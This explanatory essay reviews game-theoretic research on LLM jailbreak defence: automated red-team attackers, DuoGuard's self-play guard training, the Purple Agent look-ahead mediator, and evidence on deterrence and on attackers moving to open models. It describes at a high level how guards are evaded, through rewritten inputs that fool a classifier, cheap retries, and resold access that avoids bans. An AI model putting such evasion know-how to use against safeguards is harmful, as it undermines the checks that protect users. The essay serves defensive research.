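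OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4.1% of the time against GPT-5.6. The whole improvement can't be attributed to GPT-Red, because OpenAI had used less developed versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2 and much else changed between these models.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks new scenarios and adapts to the model | Under 4% of attacks succeed |
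| Strong attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | The model resists from just over 50% to 89% |
| Attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest | None succeed |

The adaptive-attacker test is the most demanding in one respect, because GPT-Red could develop its attacks against GPT-5.6 itself. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better. The contest prompts came from other attackers, but they were a fixed set that people had written against older models. No test in the table has an attacker that is both unfamiliar and able to adapt. Wallace and colleagues also note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists chatbot users who want forbidden information.

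### A guard trained against a generator

Self-play can also train a separate guard. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small guard called DuoGuard this way in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. Its opponent, the generator, is a language model without safety training that writes difficult examples in English, French, German and Spanish.

The generator takes a text already labelled safe or unsafe and writes eight new versions that should keep the label. The guard classifies them. The researchers add the ones it gets wrong to its training data and retrain it from scratch. Meanwhile, the generator learns to write more texts like the ones that fooled the guard.

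In the mathematical version, p_θ(y | x̃) is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label y of a rewritten text x̃. The generator's strategy is p_φ, and p_ref is the strategy it started with. The objective is:

min over p_θ, max over p_φ: E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β · KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

The quantity inside E is large when the guard is confidently wrong, so the guard tries to reduce it and the generator to increase it. KL measures how far the generator has moved from where it started, and β sets the penalty for moving. The generator's best response is to write each text with a probability proportional to:

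p_ref(x̃) · p_θ(y | x̃)^(−1/β)

Suppose the generator was equally likely to write either of two texts at first, and the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other. The generator now writes the first text, which is harder for the guard, nine times as often as the second if β is 1, but only three times as often if β is 2. A larger β therefore makes the generator react less sharply to changes in the guard.

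Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that, with a suitable β, the two players converge to it linearly, meaning that their distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. If the factor were one half, ten rounds would reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value.

That result goes further than the theorems about target models, but it assumes idealised players that each find their exact best response among all possible probability distributions over a finite set of texts. The real guard and generator are neural networks that learn from samples, and the guard trains on a growing collection of its past mistakes rather than only on the generator's current output. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DuoGuard's training converges.

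The guard would not be perfect at the equilibrium either. If the generator can turn a safe text and an unsafe text into the same wording, the guard can at best estimate how often each label is correct for that wording. The penalty also keeps the generator close to its starting point, so the equilibrium offers no guarantee against an attacker who writes very differently from the generator.

The generator can also win by producing texts with wrong labels. If it rewrites an unsafe text so heavily that the result is harmless, the text keeps its unsafe label, and a guard that correctly classifies it as safe is marked wrong. To limit this, Deng and colleagues give the generator separate instructions for safe and unsafe texts and filter the data.

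On six English benchmarks, DuoGuard had an average F1 score of 74.9, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, which is 16 times as large. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. DuoGuard took about 16 milliseconds per text, and Llama Guard 3 took about 59. Llama Guard 3 scored better on two of the six benchmarks, including one with harmless questions that look harmful.

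The gains from the first round of generated examples were largest in Spanish and German. Those languages made up less than a tenth of the original data but over half of the new examples, so part of the improvement probably came from having more Spanish and German text. Deng and colleagues used only fixed benchmarks, so they did not measure whether a guard trained against an adaptive generator resists an adaptive attacker.

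### A mediator that searches ahead

Self-play prepares a model before anyone uses it. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) instead proposes simulating attacks during a conversation. Its Purple Agent mediates between the user and the target model, combining the roles of a red team, which attacks, and a blue team, which defends.

One approach models the conversation as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a reply and the attacker sees it before choosing the next prompt. The defender therefore has to consider how the attacker might use each reply, since even a harmless reply can help with the next attack. For instance, if the defender declines a request but offers a safer topic, the attacker can build a follow-up question on that topic.

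Nobody can explore every continuation, so the Purple Agent samples some. After the target model gives a safe reply, the agent generates several follow-up prompts that an attacker might try and tests them on the model. It stores any that produce a harmful answer, along with any real prompt that has done so. It then blocks new prompts that are too similar in meaning to a stored one. The method of choosing follow-ups comes from robotics, where it helps a robot find a path through an unfamiliar space.

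### Safety in the neighbourhood of a conversation

Han and Zhu describe the aim as a local ε-equilibrium. Let v(h) be 1 if the conversation h has produced a jailbreak and 0 if it has not. Let v̄(h) be the average success rate of the sampled prompts that the attacker could try nearby. The condition is:

v̄(h) ≤ v(h) + ε, with v(h) ≠ 1

The small number ε is how much the attacker may still gain on average by trying something nearby. The requirement that v(h) is not 1 is necessary because the inequality always holds after a successful attack, when the attacker can't do any better. Han and Zhu distinguish three situations:

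- In a defender error, v(h) is 1. The attack has worked, although the defender could have blocked it.
- In fragile safety, v(h) is 0 but v̄(h) is high. The current prompt failed, but many similar ones would succeed.
- In a local equilibrium, v(h) is 0 and v̄(h) is close to 0, so similar prompts rarely work.

Suppose the agent samples 20 nearby prompts. If 12 of them would succeed, v̄(h) is 0.6 and the conversation is safe only by luck. If one would succeed, v̄(h) is 0.05, and the condition holds for ε = 0.05.

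However, an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and this condition limits only the attacker's average gain. At an ordinary equilibrium, by contrast, no change of strategy helps the attacker. The condition is still met if one prompt in 20 succeeds, and an attacker who sampled prompts in the same way would find a successful one after about 20 attempts.

### What the Purple Agent stopped

Han and Zhu tested the agent against an automated attacker that concentrated on the most promising lines of conversation. The table shows the number of jailbreaks in 100 rounds, averaged over five runs.

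| Target model | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |

The results varied a lot between runs, and the small difference for Llama could be due to chance. With 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, the number of jailbreaks fell from 79 to 39.4. The agent blocked only about 19 prompts per run in that test, fewer than the jailbreaks it seems to have prevented. This is probably because the attacker builds new prompts from earlier ones, so blocking a prompt also prevents the attacks that would have been built from it.

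Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks as evidence that the agent would rarely interfere with ordinary use. But all the prompts in the experiment came from the attacker, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent refuses harmless users. A rule based on similarity could easily block a legitimate question that is worded like a dangerous one.

The simulations also take a lot of computation. If the agent tried five follow-ups after every safe reply, the target model would answer six prompts instead of one. A provider could first screen conversations with a guard that uses less computation and run the agent only on those it flags, but the agent would then miss attacks that begin innocently, which looking ahead should catch.

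The attacker in these tests explored prompts with the same kind of search that the agent uses to predict attacks. An attacker using another method could try prompts that the agent never samples. Even a perfect local equilibrium covers only prompts close in meaning to the current conversation, and the attacker can always move beyond them by starting a new conversation about something else.

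## How well the game models match what has been observed

The game models make four predictions that researchers can compare with how attackers and guards behave.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guards fail where attempts are cheap and flags carry no penalty | Supported | Few comparisons with attackers who do face penalties |
| Penalties can replace some detection | Untested | Little public data on what attackers do after a ban |
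| Attackers move to less protected targets | Supported in direction | Attackers may choose open models for their price |
| Defenders trained in self-play resist unfamiliar attackers | Supported in part, contradicted in its strongest form | Little testing of separate guards |

### Cheap attempts without penalties

The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack fits the first prediction well, since it beat Anthropic's guard for $330 using accounts exempt from bans. Ordinary attackers also rely on easy retries. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says hackers who use older open models can easily overcome the safeguards, and at worst can start a new session and try again. According to developers' own figures in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025),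 attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection still succeed about half the time.

None of this evidence compares attackers who face penalties with similar attackers who don't. A much simpler theory, that people who keep trying sometimes succeed, would predict the same results.

Attackers also do not always succeed easily when they can query a guard with little penalty. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme presumably faced no bans for triggering the guard, yet they found only one serious weakness in its newest system, and the UK institute's attack took months of expert work. The prediction therefore holds only if the game model accounts for the time and skill an attempt requires.

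### Penalties in place of detection

Under the deterrence condition, a guard can miss more attacks and still deter attackers if each flag carries a penalty. Companies do impose such penalties. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a list of disrupted operations isn't enough to tell how many people gave up, came back with new accounts or never tried because they expected a ban.

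There is some evidence that safeguards in general limit misuse. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined 97,895 AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. It found that AI had changed cybercrime very little, and it gives guardrails part of the credit. However, guardrails include a model's refusals as well as any action a company takes against an account, so this finding is only weak evidence about the effect of penalties alone.

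### Attackers who switch models

A security game predicts that attackers choose the target with the highest expected gain, which isn't always the least protected one. In the earlier example of an attack worth 100 that costs 5 per attempt, a guard without penalties had to catch 95% of attempts to make the attacker stop. Suppose the attacker could instead use a weaker open model without a guard and gain 40 after costs. The attacker would then gain more from the open model once the guard catches more than 55% of attempts.

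But the attacker who switches still gains 40. A provider that counts only attacks on its own model would conclude that it had deterred this attacker and overestimate the harm it had prevented.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to CyberScoop, NCSC officials wrote that attackers pair automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

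Someone who buys resold access may still be sending requests to a guarded commercial model, but a ban falls on the reseller's account, which reduces the buyer's penalty for a flag in the game. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer avoids both the guard and the ban, which leaves detection to the organisations under attack. Those organisations have a reasonable chance of detecting attacks for now, because the tools are noisy and easy to detect, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

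The NCSC's account supports the direction of the prediction but doesn't show that guards drove these attackers away from commercial models. They may have chosen open models mainly because they are cheap.

Unguarded alternatives are easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download, although many users lack the skill or motive to remove them. Users can also download a model that someone else has altered. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 open models with modified safeguards and tens of millions of downloads. Download counts don't measure how many people used these models to cause harm.

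Other evidence suggests that many attackers stay with mainstream products. Hughes and colleagues found that cybercriminals mostly used them rather than tools built for crime. Sellers advertised jailbroken models on the forums, but users rarely discussed whether these models were useful. Most of these data predate the rise that the NCSC reported.

Almost all the cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more heavily guarded Fable and the restricted Mythos models appeared in only one case, an attempt at distillation. This could mean that attackers prefer the less protected models, but Fable was available for only about two months of the period the report covers. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases instead of typical ones, and it can't observe people who left for another company's model.

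Safeguards may be worth adding to an open model even if they can be removed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models safeguards that deter some opportunistic users but also hinder defenders. If opportunistic misuse does 10 units of harm and the safeguards deter 30% of it, they prevent 3 units, so they are worthwhile as long as hindering defenders does less than 3 units of harm, other things being equal. Skilled attackers' ability to remove the safeguards doesn't change this calculation.

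### Defenders facing unfamiliar attackers

Self-play made target models more resistant to several kinds of attack that they had not trained against, which supports a modest version of the prediction. Experiments on the models researchers have trained contradict the strongest version, that no attack prompt works. For example, the best attack on a model trained with MAGIC still succeeded on most requests.

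The theorems still hold at an equilibrium, but a developer can't use them to predict how a trained model will perform. For separate guards, the prediction is largely untested, since DuoGuard's developers tested it only on fixed benchmarks.

### When a detector changes the wrong behaviour

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) proves that detectors of AI-written work, which schools and academic conferences use, can reduce what they measure without achieving their purpose. The paper does not cover harmful requests.

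In one model, an author decides how much of a task to give to an AI and how much to edit the result. The detector flags work in which one attribute, such as the number of stylistic quirks typical of AI, exceeds a threshold. A flag carries a penalty. Introducing the detector never increases the attribute it measures, but it can lead some authors to use AI more.

Suppose each quirk lowers an essay's value by 1. The author's own draft has two quirks and the AI's has six, but the AI's arguments are worth 3.5 more. The detector flags any draft with more than one quirk. The effort of editing down to one quirk subtracts 2.5 from the net value of the author's draft and 5.5 from that of the AI's. These invented numbers give the drafts the following net values.

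| | Author's own draft | AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| No detector, unedited | −2 | −2.5 |
| With the detector, after editing | −3.5 | −3 |

The author prefers to write the essay alone when there is no detector. The detector forces the author to edit the draft, whether it is their own or the AI's, and editing removes the main drawback of the AI's version. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because the detector doesn't flag the edited essay.

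Jagadeesan and colleagues also identify conditions under which a detector never increases AI use. One is that writers can't evade it by editing. Another is that the attribute it measures improves the work, so removing that attribute gives writers no extra reason to use AI. Even then, quality can fall if writers give up the AI's better arguments to avoid being flagged.

The researchers compared these results with word use in computer-science abstracts. Many more style words became popular and then declined between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier three-year periods. This fits their model, but newer language models may simply use those words less.

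For guards, the analogy suggests that a drop in flags after a threshold change is poor evidence that misuse has fallen, since attackers may only have changed their wording. It also suggests looking for features that attackers can't remove without making the answer less useful. An output guard that recognises dangerous information may do this better than an input guard that recognises suspicious phrasing. The analogy is imperfect, partly because users in the model know exactly what the detector will flag.

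### Payoffs that nobody has measured

A common objection to the game models is that their payoffs are guesses, and Majumdar and Chavan call their own numbers illustrative. In their simulated race between attacker and defender, the attacker won 49.8% of the time, close to the 50% given by their formula. But the simulation uses the same assumptions as the formula, so this agreement is not evidence about real attackers.

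Some of the models' advice doesn't depend on exact payoffs. In the race, faster repair never makes a successful attack more likely, whatever an attack is worth. The advice on how much to spend is more sensitive to payoffs. In the earlier example, when repair was expensive, full deterrence was worthwhile only if a unit of discovery cost at most 1. If an attack is worth twice as much to the attacker, this limit drops to 0.5.

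Security games have also proved useful outside AI despite uncertain payoffs. Kim and colleagues say that using them in areas such as airport security has saved the US government over $100 million. A chatbot provider may have an advantage over an airport, because it probably receives far more attempted attacks to learn from. But Kim and colleagues consider learning how attackers behave from the limited records of jailbreaks and safety tests to be an open problem.

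### Too many prompts to list

Another objection is that a game needs a list of strategies, while the number of possible prompts has no practical limit. One reply is to model families of attacks instead of individual prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing finds one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that testers found, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to block them all. If the attacks form 20 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 72.

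The reply depends on repairs that generalise, and the improved detector that Lee and colleagues attacked again is a discouraging example. It also depends on testers keeping a high enough chance of finding the attacks that remain. If the chance of finding a particular attack falls over successive rounds as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the testers will eventually find it, because the sum of these chances grows without limit. If the chance falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the testers will never find it.

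### Training that may go in circles

An equilibrium is a poor prediction if training never reaches it. A defender may learn to resist a new attack while forgetting how to resist an old one, and the attacker can then return to the old one.

In a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, players who respond to the average of each other's past choices approach an equilibrium on average, even though their individual choices can keep cycling. Keeping old attacks in the training data is a rough version of this, and DuoGuard's developers do something similar with the guard's past mistakes. However, this result assumes exact best responses, as does the convergence theorem for DuoGuard.

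Developers can check for cycling by saving the attacker at regular intervals and running every saved version against the latest defender. If an early attacker succeeds again, the defender has lost its protection against that attacker.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Most of the models also assume that attackers know the guard's catch rate and choose the best response to it. Real attackers know less and have other motives. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to cybercrime value social connections as much as knowledge, and that those with little skill get more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools.

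Kim and colleagues argue that it is cautious to assume a well-informed attacker, since a policy that works when attackers know part of it will probably also work when they know less. That argument is reasonable for what attackers know, but less so for the assumption that they are rational. In the earlier game between a provider and an attacker, a provider that was strict slightly more than 80% of the time lost only about 8, because a rational attacker stayed away. If the attacker attacks anyway, the provider loses about 26, more than the 20 it would lose by always being strict.

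Quantal response is one way to repair the models. It assumes that attackers choose better options more often, but not always. If option i has an expected payoff of U_i, the attacker chooses it with probability:

P(i) = e^(λ·U_i) / Σ e^(λ·U_j)

The sum runs over all the options. The number λ measures how precisely the attacker responds to payoffs. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. The table applies this to the provider's game with λ set to 1.

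| How often the guard is strict | Chance of attack, quantal response | Provider's loss, rational attacker | Provider's loss, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 38% | 8.2 | 14.7 |
| 94% | 3% | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 0.7% | 10 | 10.1 |

When the provider is strict 82% of the time, attacking is only slightly worse than staying away, so an attacker who makes mistakes will often attack anyway. The provider does best against this attacker by being strict about 94% of the time. A guard that only just meets the deterrence condition is therefore a bad choice if attackers make mistakes.

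Quantal response adds another unknown, λ, which researchers have to estimate from behaviour. If they can choose λ freely, they may fit almost any attack rate in a game this small, so a fair test would estimate λ in one period and use it to predict behaviour in another. The formula also assumes that attackers know the average payoffs, even if they respond imprecisely, so researchers would need a different model for an attacker who wrongly believes that bans are rare.

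### Data that would test the models

AI companies are in the best position to test these predictions, because they can record what happens on each account before and after they change a threshold. They would need at least four measurements:

- Attempts per account, including how many follow the first flag.
- Flags and bans, with their dates.
- New accounts that appear to belong to someone the company has banned.
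- Harmful answers that attackers actually obtained, as judged by a separate grader.

Changing the threshold changes the number of flags even if nobody behaves differently. The company should therefore score traffic from before and after the change with the same separate classifier and have people review a sample. It should also compare accounts that received the new threshold with similar accounts that didn't, since a new model or a widely shared jailbreak could change the number of attempts at the same time.

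To test whether penalties can replace detection, a company could keep the guard's threshold fixed and randomly assign accounts to different ban policies. It could then loosen the guard for the group with faster bans and check whether that group got harmful answers more often. This test would be irresponsible for biological weapons but might be acceptable for spam.

Banning people reduces attempts by closing their accounts, even if it deters no one, so the company would have to measure deterrence among people who can still use the service. Suppose 40% of suspected attackers try again after their first flag under one policy, and 35% do under another that warns them the next flag will bring a ban. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

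Majumdar and Chavan also call for long-term records of repairs, to show whether fixes work on related attacks and how often later updates undo them. Displacement is harder to measure because a company can't follow attackers who leave. Companies could compare how many attempts each receives after one of them tightens its guard, but they would still miss anyone who had switched to running an open model at home.
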